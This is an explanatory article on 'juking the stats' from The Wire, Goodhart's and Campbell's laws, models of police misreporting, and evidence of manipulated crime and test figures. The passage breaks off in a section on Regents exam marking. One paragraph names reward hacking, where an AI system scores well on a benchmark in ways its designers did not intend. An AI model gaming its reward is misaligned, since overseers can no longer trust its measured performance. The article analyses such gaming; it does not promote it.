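# "Juking the stats" and Goodhart's law

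## The phrase, the scene it comes from and the laws it stands for

"Juking the stats" is American slang for making a rewarded number look better without improving the thing it measures. The phrase became famous through *The Wire*, a crime drama about Baltimore that ran on HBO from 2002 to 2008, in which police commanders manipulate crime figures and school officials manipulate test scores in this way. People now quote it as a popular version of two older ideas from social science. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Campbell's law holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. Both ideas concern proxy measures, which are numbers used in place of something harder to observe, such as recorded robberies as a measure of public safety.

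### The scene

The line comes from "Know Your Place", the ninth episode of the fourth season, which HBO first showed on November 12, 2006. Roland "Prez" Pryzbylewski has left the police and teaches mathematics at a middle school. At a staff meeting, the assistant principal announces that teachers in every subject will spend class time on sample questions for the language arts part of the state test. Prez asks what the test can then assess in the children. "Nothing, it assesses us," a colleague answers, in the transcript published by Bill Moyers Journal, a public television interview programme. If the scores rise, officials can say that the schools are improving. Prez recognises this from his police work. "Making robberies into larcenies, making rapes disappear," he says, adding that this is how majors become colonels.

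The police half of his comparison depends on how officers classify crimes. Robbery means taking property by force or threat, and larceny means taking it without either. An officer who records a robbery as a larceny removes it from the count of violent crime, although the crime itself has not changed. This is called downgrading, which means recording a crime as a less serious one so that it drops out of the figures people watch. An officer can also remove a rape from the figures altogether by marking the report "unfounded", meaning that the police have concluded no crime took place. In *David Simon on Baltimore’s Anguish* (Keller, 2015), Simon, who created the series, described a working rule that an armed robbery became a larceny if officers had only the victim's description of a gun and no recovered weapon.

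The school tries to raise its scores by changing what it teaches. The pupils answer the questions themselves, and nobody falsifies a mark. According to Salon (2006), Prez had been making progress by teaching probability with dice, a game his pupils knew from the street corner. He then had to turn his mathematics class into an English class to lift the school's weak language arts scores on the annual test under No Child Left Behind, the federal law that made schools answer for yearly results. Score inflation occurs when scores rise by more than what students know. In the episode, the drill does not achieve even that. The class is bored, the practice answers show that no one understands the material, and Prez gives up the drill.

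### The meetings behind the joke

Prez says, "I've been here before," and viewers had already seen similar pressure on the police in the third season of HBO's *The Wire*. In its first episode, "Time After Time" (2004), a city councilman attacks the police leadership over rising crime, and the mayor suggests that lower figures would weaken his attack. At the next meeting of district commanders, Deputy Commissioner Rawls orders a 5 percent cut in felonies for the year and fewer than 275 murders, and says he does not care how they do it. Major Colvin, six months from retirement, points out that a commander can reclassify an aggravated assault or "unfound" a robbery, "but how do you make a body disappear?" Commissioner Burrell replies that he will replace anyone who cannot deliver the numbers.

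Burrell follows through two episodes later, in HBO's *Dead Soldiers*, when he dismisses the Eastern District commander in front of his peers. The other commanders start reclassifying their incident reports. Colvin forbids his staff to do the same, and arrives at the next meeting with the only felony report that shows an increase. In HBO's account of these meetings, nobody orders a false report. Rawls sets a number, Burrell sets a penalty, and they leave the method to the people who control the paperwork.

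Colvin's question about the body also points to a limit on the trick, because murders are hard to hide. A corpse goes to a medical examiner, and in Maryland, as Simon told Keller, that office reports to the state health department. The murder count is therefore close to an independent check, meaning a second measure of the same thing that the people being judged cannot easily alter and are not rewarded for. It falls short of that definition because commanders are judged on murders too.

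The real-life model for these meetings is CompStat, which the New York City Police Department began in April 1994 under Commissioner William Bratton and his deputy Jack Maple. Until then the department had compiled crime statistics every six months. Under CompStat, precincts reported daily, and at weekly meetings senior officers questioned commanders, harshly early on, about the trends in their areas and what they planned to do about them. Within eighteen months the department had removed about three-quarters of the commanders for failing to bring their numbers down. Recorded crime fell, and police forces in the United States and abroad copied the system. Scholars still disagree about how much of the fall CompStat caused, because crime also fell in cities that policed differently.

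Baltimore brought in both the method, which it spelled "Comstat", and people from New York. Ed Norris, a deputy commissioner in New York from 1996 to 2000, went on to lead the Baltimore police under Mayor Martin O'Malley, and he plays a detective called Ed Norris in *The Wire*. The system has a sensible purpose, which is to find out quickly where crime is rising and make someone responsible for it. But the chief uses the figures to decide where to send officers, and the careers of the commanders who supply them depend on the same figures.

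### Where "juke" comes from

In American football, to juke an opponent is to fool him with a feint. According to Merriam-Webster, the verb probably comes from the English dialect word "jouk", to cheat or deceive, and its first known use was in 1967. Shapiro (2025), in *Juke (Verb, Football) Not in OED*, found an earlier use from September 1951, when the *Philadelphia Inquirer* wrote of three players who could "juke defenders out of position". The American Heritage Dictionary (2022) lists this verb separately from the "juke" in "jukebox", which probably comes from a word meaning bad, wicked or disorderly. The statistical sense is an easy extension of the football one, with the public being fooled instead of the defender.

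It is less clear whether police officers said "juking the stats" before television writers did. An article for the Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute in Michigan, called the phrase "police slang" in 2006. The article is probably not independent evidence, even though A Way with Words' *juke* entry dates it to October 24, nineteen days before the episode aired. It is a review of the season and ties the phrase to Prez, and *Salon* had described the test-preparation plot as early as September 20, so reviewers had evidently seen episodes in advance. The dictionary entry gives no older example. The Canadian blog datalibre.ca's post on *The Wire* reproduces a definition that attributes the verb to "American street slang" instead. Ed Burns, who wrote the series with Simon, was a Baltimore detective for twenty years and could well have brought the phrase with him, but that is a guess.

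### Simon's three claims

In April 2009 Simon generalized the joke to any figure that depicts institutional progress and can help a politician get elected or an official get promoted, such as test scores, crime statistics or arrests. As soon as someone invents the category, he told Moyers, "50 people in that institution will be at work" on making it look as if progress is occurring when none is. He included Wall Street's mortgage securities and his own trade, journalism, and concluded that "the same game is played everywhere".

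Three claims sit inside that answer:

1. People will game any number that earns them promotion.
2. The progress that the number then reports is not real.
3. Every institution does this.

One of these claims can be false while another is true. People may try to game a number and fail, or they may game it while what it measures also improves. Simon has allowed for the latter in Baltimore, telling Keller that the first fall in murders under Norris was "legitimate". Taken literally, then, the second claim is stronger than Simon's own account of the city he knows best. The third is stronger still, because it covers institutions where neither he nor Burns ever worked.

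Simon saw the earlier period first-hand as a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*, where he covered the police for about twelve years, from the early 1980s to the early 1990s. He told Moyers that this gave him a "front row seat" on how officials emptied crime figures of meaning. He left the paper in 1995, before O'Malley became mayor and before the New York methods arrived, so his account of the O'Malley years relies on what sources told him and on his reasoning from published figures. His detailed stories about felonies disappearing from the figures in those years came from veteran officers who, he told Keller, would not talk to a journalist but would share a beer with a television writer and let him take notes on cocktail napkins. Simon has since argued that the O'Malley administration "began juking stats" in earnest when murders stopped falling, which O'Malley denies.

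The school material came from Burns, who taught social studies in Baltimore's public schools for seven years after leaving the police. Simon told Moyers that Burns "pulled all that through the keyhole for season four". Education Week (2006) described Burns as wary of the idea that the season was a vehicle for his views on education. He was more outspoken on the show's website, calling its picture of an inner-city school system "a very generous one" in a remark quoted in the Mackinac Center article.

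### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. He was thinking of economists' estimates of how much money the public would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. Policymakers hoped to use that relation to steer the money supply, but it stopped holding in the early 1970s. People didn't have to cheat for this to happen, because banks and their customers behaved differently under the new policy.

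Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, gave his law its best-known wording in a 1976 paper. He wrote that the more a quantitative social indicator is used to make decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His examples included crime figures and school achievement tests, which Prez connects thirty years later.

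Campbell's sentence has two halves, and the phrase from *The Wire* covers both without distinguishing them. One half is about corrupted numbers, such as the false record created when a robbery is downgraded. The other is about corrupted activity, as in Simon's favourite example on Bill Moyers Journal. An officer who makes forty to sixty drug arrests gets promoted over a colleague who has solved one rape or robbery, so officers learn to search pockets instead of investigating. The arrests took place and the tally is accurate, but the policing has got worse. Merriam-Webster quotes an even neater case from a 2025 *New Yorker* article, in which adding a teaspoon of sugar makes a pudding worse but brings it within federal nutrition rules by actually lowering its proportion of saturated fat.

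An auditor checking the files can catch a false entry, but would find nothing wrong with the drug arrests or the pudding. Test drilling can do both kinds of damage at once, because it takes time from other teaching and makes the score a less accurate measure of what pupils know.

The wording most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from Marilyn Strathern, a British anthropologist. Writing about university audits in 1997, she said, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Silicon Continent, an economics newsletter that sets the sentence beside the Prez scene, credits it to Goodhart, as many others do. Strathern's version is catchier and makes a stronger claim. Goodhart described a tendency in correlations that policymakers try to exploit, whereas her sentence covers every measure and allows no exceptions.

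Goodhart's famous sentence appeared a year before Campbell's, but Jeff Rodamar argued in the statistics magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell has the better claim to have come first, because versions of his idea go back to 1969. Simon's theory is closer to Campbell's because it is about officials under pressure, while Goodhart's original law can apply without pressure on anyone's career.

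### How the phrase spread

Political scientists and management writers took up the phrase within a few years of the interview. Wallace's conference paper *Juking the Stats* (2011) used the Prez scene as its epigraph. Mother Jones' *Just Like in “The Wire,” Real FBI Crime Stats Are “Juked”* (2012) applied the phrase to the crime figures that police departments send to the FBI. Devpolicy's blog post *Wired* used it to warn about evaluations of foreign aid projects, and economists have since used it to introduce a formal model in which numbers are rewarded.

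The most interesting of these borrowings is Stid and Forti (2012), *What “The Wire” Has to Teach Us about Nonprofit Performance Measurement*, because they partly disagree with Simon. They accept his line about the fifty people for figures that an institution reports to outsiders to win money or favour, but find a counterexample in the series. (The Drucker Institute's *Down to The Wire* also quotes the line for its management readers.) Bubbles, a heroin addict, counts his days of sobriety with a Narcotics Anonymous group. The number matters first to him, the group expects failure, and his sponsor knows him well enough to challenge a lie. A plot line in a drama proves nothing about real institutions, but it suggests that Simon's "anything that is a stat" should cover only stats that bring a reward from people who cannot see the work.

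In artificial intelligence, the closest equivalent of the state test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The closest equivalent of juking is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers who write about either tend to cite Goodhart by name, as OpenAI did in the title of a 2022 research post, "Measuring Goodhart's law". This may be more than academic habit, because Prez's phrase implies someone manipulating the numbers to get promoted, and Goodhart's law doesn't require that motive.

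## What theory says about numbers that people are rewarded for

Suppose a police district reports fewer robberies this year than last, and its commander benefits from the drop. He may have had officers record some robberies as lesser crimes. He may have moved officers from burglaries and domestic assaults to robberies because headquarters counts robberies, so that robberies fell but the district got no safer. Or he may have made the district safer. Only the first two are juking, but headquarters could receive the same figure in all three cases.

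Whether moving effort counts as juking depends on what the number is meant to measure. The commander has done what the city asked if it only wants fewer robberies, but if it uses robberies as a measure of public safety, he has juked the figure without making any false entries. Eckhouse (2020), who also studied police data, built a model in which monitoring by metrics pushes even public-spirited officers into work that does not serve the public. Computer scientists make a similar distinction when they study people who adapt to automated decisions. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) separates people who report false information about themselves from people who really change.

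### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Numbers can also mislead when nobody is trying to improve them. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) consider a regulator, meaning anyone who acts on a number, who cares about a goal but can see only a metric. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the metric to collapse. They describe four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

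The regressional variant comes from noise. If the metric equals the goal plus a random error, anyone who picks the highest scores also tends to pick lucky errors. FlowingData's *the crime machine* (2018) describes a CompStat meeting in Los Angeles where the counts were so small that the percentages swung widely. A district that averages ten robberies a month will often record seven or thirteen by chance, a swing of 30 percent. If chance accounts for half of the variance between districts (and both halves follow a bell curve), the best estimate for a commander who looks 20 points better than average is that he is 10 points better. A chief who promotes him will probably be disappointed, even though everyone has been honest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact metric.

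In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Reading speed may track comprehension well in most classrooms, but a school that selects its fastest readers may end up choosing students who skim. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2021) describes a possible case in policing. In its model, officers divide their effort between patrol and investigation. As performance incentives get stronger, crime first falls and then rises, while the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police count as solved, keeps improving. The clearance rate is therefore a reasonable guide to safety only when the incentives are weak.

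That is a theoretical result, and the evidence for this family of models is mixed. According to a Center for Growth and Opportunity summary of the paper, too much scrutiny could make officers police less for fear of false arrests, which would raise crime while lowering the reported rate. In the published version, Adamson and Rentschler (2025) ran an experiment that varied the severity of the reprimand an officer could face for punishing the innocent. Stronger reprimands raised civilians' incomes and did not change crime.

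The causal variant arises when the regulator's own action changes how the metric relates to the goal. One example is Secure Communities, an American programme that involved local police in detecting unauthorized immigrants. *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that the programme made Hispanic victims less likely to report crimes and increased offending against Hispanics. The two effects cancelled out, so the number of reported crimes did not change. Because the programme altered victims' willingness to report, the count stopped tracking crime without any officer having to misfile a report.

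Only the adversarial variant requires an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant by where the agent's goals come from. They consider the case where the agent brings its own goals the closest to Campbell's law. When the regulator creates the goal by offering a reward, they call it a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

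Both of Prez's examples are adversarial, and both are cobra effects, because the police department and the school authorities created the incentive. Downgrading crimes changes the metric directly without changing the amount of crime. Manheim and Garrabrant's school equivalent is a teacher who changes grades. They class this as causal if the teacher is the regulator, but note that it is a different case if the teacher is an agent answering to someone else. Drilling pupils for a test instead changes a cause of the scores. General test-taking skill helps pupils on many tests, so training it raises scores and weakens the relationship between those scores and other evidence of learning. This would also be causal if Prez were drilling his class for a test he had set for his own use, but his school drills pupils because officials will judge the school on the results.

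"Juking the stats", the phrase from *The Wire*, is therefore narrower than Goodhart's law. Luck, extreme values and the side effects of a policy can all make a number misleading without anyone gaming it. A misleading figure doesn't prove that anyone gamed it, so it isn't enough to support Simon's first claim, that people will game any number that earns them promotion. A department could also dismiss every dishonest commander and still have a bad measure.

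### Steady and rising misreporting

Even when officers do alter records, the effect on the crime trend depends on whether they alter a larger share than before. Suppose a city has 1,000 robberies in each of two years. Officers record 5 percent of them as larcenies in the first year and 15 percent in the second. Recorded robberies fall from 950 to 850, or 10.5 percent.

Now suppose that officers downgrade 15 percent of robberies in both years, and that true robberies fall from 1,000 to 900. Recorded robberies fall from 850 to 765, which is too low in each year but still shows the true decline of 10 percent. Recorded robberies equal true robberies multiplied by the share that officers record correctly, so when that share stays constant, it cancels out of any percentage comparison.

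A commander who relies only on downgrading crimes to show a fall every year must downgrade a larger share of them each time. FlowingData quotes an account of this at CompStat, in which a commander cheated and was promoted, and his successor, who had to beat the false number, "had to cheat a little bit more". If true robberies stay at 1,000 a year and a district meets a target like Rawls's 5 percent cut on paper each year, it must downgrade 5 percent of them in the first year, almost 10 percent in the second and about 40 percent by the tenth. A successor who then stopped the practice would report a rise of 67 percent, although the true number had not changed. This gives each new commander a strong reason to continue, even if he dislikes the practice.

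### Misreporting as a strategy

The robbery example takes the share of misreported crimes as given. *Juking the Stats: Policing, Misreporting, and Policy Evaluation*, by Michael Gibilisco of Caltech and Carlo Horz of Washington University in St. Louis, treats misreporting as a choice. The *Review of Economic Studies* accepted the paper in November 2026. It describes a game between an offender, who may commit a crime, and an enforcer, who chooses how much effort to make and then how to report the outcome. According to Gibilisco's posts about a 2023 draft, the enforcer may lie to signal that it chose appropriate enforcement behaviour.

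That motive works only if two conditions hold. First, the enforcer must care what others believe. *Public Outcry and Police Behavior*, a separate model of policing, explains that officers care because their superiors cannot monitor them perfectly and superiors' opinions affect retention, promotion and pay. Second, the true outcome must not fully reveal the enforcer's effort. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, another model of law enforcement, shows that different levels of monitoring can produce the same number of detections. If police catch one in ten of 100 offenders, they detect ten. If they catch half and this deters all but 20, they again detect ten.

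A numerical example, much simpler than Gibilisco and Horz's game, makes their results easier to follow. A chief oversees 100 commanders and cannot see which of them work. Active policing deters crime, so a commander who works has a bad year for crime 20 percent of the time, and an idle one 80 percent. The chief judges how likely it is that each commander worked, and the commander's reputation is worth one point for each percentage point of that probability. A commander can report a bad year as a good one, but he then loses some points, which represent the risk of exposure.

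**Several equilibria.** An equilibrium is a situation in which everyone's choice makes sense given what the others do and believe. If the chief believes that nobody works, he puts every good year down to luck. A good report then earns nothing, so nobody works or lies, and the chief's belief is correct. If he believes that some commanders work, a good report earns something. Some commanders then find it worth working and some of the others find it worth lying, so this belief can also be correct. The example has more than one equilibrium because the value of a report depends on what the chief already expects. The honest equilibrium has the most crime, so accurate figures don't guarantee good policing. Gibilisco and Horz show that their game can have multiple equilibria too.

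**Over-reporting.** Gibilisco and Horz also find that enforcers can report too much crime. This could happen where a recorded offence is evidence of effort. On a drink-driving patrol, for example, an officer who works might make an arrest on 80 percent of nights and an idle one on 20 percent, so an officer could appear hard-working by inventing an offence. Whether officers over-report or under-report thus depends on which result people associate with good policing. Police Magazine's *What's Really Going On With Crime Rates* (2013) likewise observed that departments may inflate or deflate their figures, depending on their agenda.

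Surprisingly, making manipulation harder or riskier can increase misreporting. Political scientists generally have good reason to expect the opposite. Scott Cook and David Fortunato argue that police agencies report more openly where state legislatures have the resources to detect manipulation and punish it through budgets (summarised in Political Science Now's *The Politics of United States Police Statistics*).

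Gibilisco explained the exception in two steps. If an enforcer loses more by lying, it has more reason to behave well, which makes its reports more credible. Credible reports are also more tempting to fake. In the example, each extra lie makes good reports less convincing, so commanders lie until a good report gains them only as many points as the lie loses them. If a lie loses a commander 25 points, a bad year therefore loses him 25 points, whether he hides it or admits it. Working lowers his chance of a bad year by 60 percentage points, so it is worth 15 points to him. If a lie loses him 50 points, working is worth 30. Suppose that ten commanders are willing to work for 15 points, and fifty for 30.

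| | A lie costs 25 points | A lie costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders who work | 10 | 50 |
| True number of bad years | 74 | 50 |
| Bad years reported as good | 3 | 10 |
| Bad years on the record | 71 | 40 |
| Chance that a commander with a good report worked | 28% | 70% |
| Chance that a commander with a bad report worked | 3% | 20% |

Lying has tripled, even though the penalty for each lie has doubled and there are fewer bad years to hide. This result depends on the assumption that the higher penalty leads many more commanders to work. If only the original ten had worked, an honest good report would have been worth about 28 points more than a bad one, and nobody would have accepted a 50-point penalty to fake it. The result is a reason to be careful with penalties, but it does not show that they usually fail.

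It also complicates Simon's second claim, that the progress is not real. The right-hand column has more juking than before but much less crime. A reformer who looked only at the number of false reports would think that the stricter penalties had failed.

**Misleading policy effects.** Under the same reform, true bad years fell by 32 percent but recorded ones fell by about 44 percent, so the records overstate the improvement. Gibilisco and Horz show that a change's effect on reported crime will not equal its effect on true crime, and that researchers may overestimate or underestimate the true effect. This result depends on the assumption that the enforcer adjusts its lying to how people behave. Anything that changes crime then changes misreporting too, so researchers can't rely on a constant share of crimes being misreported, which kept the trend accurate in the robbery example.

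Gibilisco illustrated this with economic opportunity. Suppose a jobs programme cuts the actual number of robberies from 1,000 to 900. If officers downgraded 5 percent of robberies before the programme and 15 percent afterwards, recorded robberies fall from 950 to 765, or 19.5 percent, and the programme seems almost twice as effective as it is. If the downgraded share instead falls from 15 percent to 5 percent, recorded robberies rise from 850 to 855 and the programme seems useless. Choosing at random which districts get the programme would not solve this, because randomization deals with differences that existed beforehand, and here the programme itself changes how officers record crime. A researcher would need a measure of robberies that does not depend on the police.

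## What police and school records show

Few crimes leave a record outside police files, so researchers who want to know whether officers juke the figures have often had to ask the officers or look for patterns that honest recording would not produce.

### What retired officers remember

For *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014) emailed an anonymous questionnaire to 4,069 retired New York City officers in March 2012, and 48 percent replied. They excluded people who had retired before 1981 or gave no usable retirement date, which left 1,770 respondents of all ranks. They asked whether respondents personally knew of any case in which someone had changed a crime report to make the numbers look better, and how much pressure managers had put on precinct staff, on a scale from 1 to 10. In their questions, "index crime" means the serious offences that CompStat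 meetings concentrate on.

| | Retired 1981–1993 (before CompStat) | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of at least one altered report | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Knew of five or more | 15% | 13% | 28% |
| Average pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Average pressure to downgrade index crime | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Average pressure to report accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

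Almost a third of the officers who retired before CompStat knew of altered reports, so CompStat did not create the practice. The share was barely higher among officers who retired in CompStat's first eight years, but much higher among those who retired later.

However, the three groups had different amounts of time to draw on. The questionnaire told anyone who retired in 1994 or later to answer only about events from 1994 onwards. An officer who retired in 1996 could report on about two years, one who retired in 2012 could report on eighteen, and the pre-CompStat group could report on whole careers. More years bring more chances to come across at least one altered report, which probably explains part of the jump after 2002. It also means that manipulation may have increased earlier than the table suggests, because the middle group had at most eight years in which to see what the oldest group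 saw over whole careers. (The oldest group also had more time to forget.)

This problem affects the pressure ratings less because they don't count incidents. They also point to a change after 2002. In CompStat's early years, officers felt more pressure to reduce crime but slightly more pressure to record it accurately too. Among the later retirees, the pressure for accuracy fell back while the pressure to downgrade rose sharply. Eterno and colleagues suggest that further falls in recorded crime became harder to achieve honestly because it had already fallen by more than 60 percent by 2001. Simon described the same sequence in Baltimore.

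Retired officers have less to fear from telling the truth than serving ones, but nobody can check an anonymous answer. "Personal knowledge" could include something a colleague had told them, and several officers could know about the same case. Publicity may also have affected the answers. Nineteen days before the survey went out, the *Village Voice* reported that a secret department inquiry had confirmed allegations by Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer who had taped his supervisors.

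The survey also can't measure how many crimes were misrecorded, because more than half of a large police force could know of an altered report even if officers altered only a few in every thousand. It provides better evidence of how crimes were misrecorded. One man who retired in 2008 described a clear robbery that was "split into its component parts-larceny and assault", both misdemeanours, on the grounds that the victim couldn't identify anyone.

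### Why rape figures are revealing

Eckhouse looked for manipulation in crime figures. Her test relies on police having much more freedom to reclassify rapes than other violent crimes. An officer who doubts a woman's account can mark her report unfounded, and there may be no other witness to contradict him. If management by numbers led to a drop mainly in recorded rapes, that would suggest officers were editing the records, since there is no obvious reason for a real improvement in safety to be concentrated there. Eckhouse finds signs of this kind of manipulation in departments that manage by numbers.

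This approach does not depend on anyone's memory or willingness to confess, but it does require the other violent crimes to be a fair comparison. The New York retirees' stories about robbery suggest that police can reclassify some of those crimes too. If officers downgrade both rape reports and the other crimes, the difference between them will understate the total juking. The test could overstate juking if something else changed how police treated rape reports around the time a department adopted the new management. Even when the test works, it detects a tendency across many departments and can't identify which reports are false.

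### Washington, D.C.

Investigators with access to the files can compare an officer's description of an event with the label he gave it. Several official bodies investigated the Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, D.C. in 2025 and 2026, and almost all had a political interest in the findings. The department had suspended a district commander, Michael Pulliam, over allegations that he had changed crime figures. President Trump, who said violent crime in the city was getting worse, cited the suspension when he sent in the National Guard and federal agents in August 2025. City officials replied that crime had been falling since 2023.

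Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee interviewed Pulliam's fellow district commanders and one suspended commander, eight people in all, for *Leadership Breakdown* (December 2025). They concluded that the police chief, Pamela Smith, had pressed commanders to lower the figures by any means necessary. The pressure focused on a daily public report that covers only nine kinds of felony. One commander had treated a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which appears in the daily report, but his superiors told him it was "endangerment with a firearm", which does not. Another commander found reports of people coming home to an open door and a missing television, which officers had recorded as unlawful entry and theft rather than burglary.

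The commanders also described the briefings where they answered for their figures. One called them "an atonement for our sins". The chief rebuked another, whose district had about thirteen robberies in one night. That commander felt like the culprit and said, "I swear I did not commit them."

The office of Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for the district and a Trump appointee, investigated separately. It reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports, interviewed more than 50 witnesses and found that police had misclassified a "significant number" of reports in ways that made crime look lower, according to Newsday (2025). Neither investigation found grounds for criminal charges. Smith, who had already announced her resignation, said she had never authorized or supported any manipulation. Mayor Muriel Bowser complained that the committee had not interviewed Smith or her assistant chiefs, and that two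 commanders had supplied 20 of the 22 long quotations critical of Smith's management.

Five days after the Republican report, the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff published a rebuttal, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), that drew on the same interviews. In it, several commanders denied that anyone had pressed them to downgrade offences. One said that hiding crime would leave his district with fewer officers, because the chief sends resources where the figures are high. Another said that most cases of endangerment with a firearm would previously have counted as unlawful discharge, a less serious offence. The rebuttal also cited a leaked draft of the US Attorney's findings. The draft listed only six misclassified endangerment cases, none of which should have been recorded as assault with a dangerous weapon. It also listed ten aggravated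 assaults that should have been recorded that way.

The rebuttal weakens the Republican claim about shootings but does little to answer the claims about burglaries and thefts. It is hard to judge which side quoted the commanders more fairly, because the Republican majority had not released the full transcripts when the Democrats wrote their rebuttal.

The police department's internal affairs division had finished its inquiry by late April 2026, and The Washington Times (2026) described the division's 554-page report in May. Investigators linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data, and 13 of them faced possible dismissal. Captain George Donigian admitted improperly labelling crimes as less severe and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment" at the briefings. According to the investigators, he had downgraded 360 theft reports to "taking property without right", an offence that the daily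 public report leaves out. Pulliam had reclassified 157 offences, but said he did so to make the records accurate. The report did not accuse Smith of ordering officials to lower the numbers, and she did not speak to the investigators. WTOP's *Multiple high-ranking DC police leaders placed on leave after crime stats probe* reported that the 13 officials went on leave with notices of proposed discipline, and that the interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, stressed that "No one was fired".

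Donigian's admission is the strongest evidence in the case because Donigian had a great deal to lose by making it. Pulliam's 157 changes are harder to interpret. Officers routinely change a classification when a video turns up or a witness takes back a story, so an investigator has to know the reason for each change.

Several officials also told internal affairs that fear of Smith had made people willing to alter figures, a situation close to the commanders' meetings in *The Wire*. That fear would explain how extensive downgrading could have happened even if Smith's denial was true, although it doesn't prove that it was.

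*The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), an inspection by the D.C. Office of the Inspector General, helps explain why nobody had stopped this earlier. The department once had a Staff Review Unit, whose examiners worked outside the patrol chain of command. They compared each classification with the officer's written account and could send a report back. The department disbanded the unit around 2013 and did not replace it. After that, catching errors fell mainly to the district commanders and their supervisors, who were themselves accountable for the totals. Someone could also change a report's classification without the officer who wrote it finding out. The inspectors examined these controls but did not try to measure the accuracy of the published figures.

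### Crime really did fall

Crime in Washington still appears to have fallen. All eight commanders, including those most critical of Smith, testified that it had dropped since 2023. By mid-December 2025 the police had counted 125 homicides, 31 percent fewer than the year before. Bowser cited hospital data showing that firearm injuries fell 33 percent in the first ten months of the year. A captain who can reclassify a theft as "taking property without right" cannot alter a hospital's count of gunshot wounds. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* reported that few people who follow crime in Washington closely, inside or outside the police, question the improvement.

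These checks are of little use for theft, the offence that Donigian downgraded most, because theft rarely sends anyone to hospital. Its true trend is therefore less certain. The trend in assaults with a dangerous weapon is also unclear. Police figures in May 2026 showed these assaults up 37 percent on the year, while killings were down 36 percent and robberies 26 percent. Such assaults may have become more common, but the department had introduced compulsory training in crime classification in February, and more accurate recording could produce the same rise.

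In *The City That Became Safe* (2011), the best-known test of this kind, the criminologist Franklin Zimring examined whether New York City's fall in recorded crime between 1990 and 2009 was real. The police figures showed homicide down by 82 percent, robbery by 84 percent and car theft by 94 percent. Zimring compared the homicide figures with the health authorities' death records and the car theft figures with insurance claims. Both outside sources confirmed the decline.

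Medical examiners' and insurers' records are good checks on police statistics because the people who keep them have different incentives. A medical examiner gains nothing if a precinct commander reports less crime. Insurers have to pay for stolen cars, so they have a reason to question false claims, and their customers have a reason to report real thefts. Insurance claims aren't completely independent of police records, since insurers often want a police report before they pay, but an officer who relabels a theft doesn't remove the claim from the insurer's records.

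The size of the decline also makes it hard to believe that false reporting explains all of it. If the true number of robberies had stayed the same, officers would have had to hide about five in every six by 2009 without victims, prosecutors or journalists noticing. Zimring's evidence is therefore a strong reply to Simon's second claim, that the progress shown by a rewarded number is not real. New York officers did alter reports, but murder and car theft also fell dramatically in the same years.

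Zimring's two checks can't show what happened to every other offence, and assault is the most contested. Eterno and colleagues cite city health statistics showing that emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, a 90 percent increase, while the police reported a substantial decline. Visits for assaults with firearms rose from 224 to 514. These statistics, which are independent of the police, appear to contradict the reported decline.

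But an independent record can have its own flaws. New York had well over a thousand shootings in 1999, so 224 emergency-room visits can't be close to a full count, and some of the later rise may come from hospitals recording the cause of injuries more often. Outside data is only a useful check if it was counted the same way throughout. Death records meet that standard much better than emergency-room codes do, so New York's fall in murder is well established, but the size of its fall in assault is less certain.

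### Texas and its two tests

A similar check is possible in schools when pupils take two tests of the same subject and only one matters to the school. In the 1990s, Texas used its own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, to rate schools. Samples of Texas pupils also took a federal test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress. It carried no stakes for pupils, teachers or schools and produced no scores for individual schools, so teachers had little reason to drill for it.

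In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Stephen Klein and three colleagues at RAND, a research organization, compared results on the state test with results on a national one. Gains were several times larger on the state test. The gap between white pupils and their Black and Hispanic classmates was closing quickly on the state test, but on the national test it was large and had grown slightly.

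If Texas pupils had learned as much as the state scores implied, their national test scores should have risen more. Some difference would be reasonable, because a state can teach topics that a national test does not cover. But a difference this large, or a racial gap that moved in opposite directions on the two tests, is harder to explain without substantial score inflation.

Yet Texas pupils' fourth-grade mathematics scores on the national test rose faster than those of pupils in the country as a whole, so the state test exaggerated a real gain in that subject. The comparison doesn't show what produced the extra points on the state test. Drilling pupils on familiar question types, excluding weak pupils and altering answer sheets could all raise state scores without raising national ones.

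### Teachers who marked their own pupils

Researchers could directly observe one method of manipulating results in New York State's Regents examinations, which pupils take to graduate from high school. Teachers used to mark the papers of pupils at their own school. The usual pass mark was 65, and 55 was enough for a lower diploma. Markers had some discretion over essays and other written answers, and a pupil with 64 needed only one more point to reach the usual pass mark.

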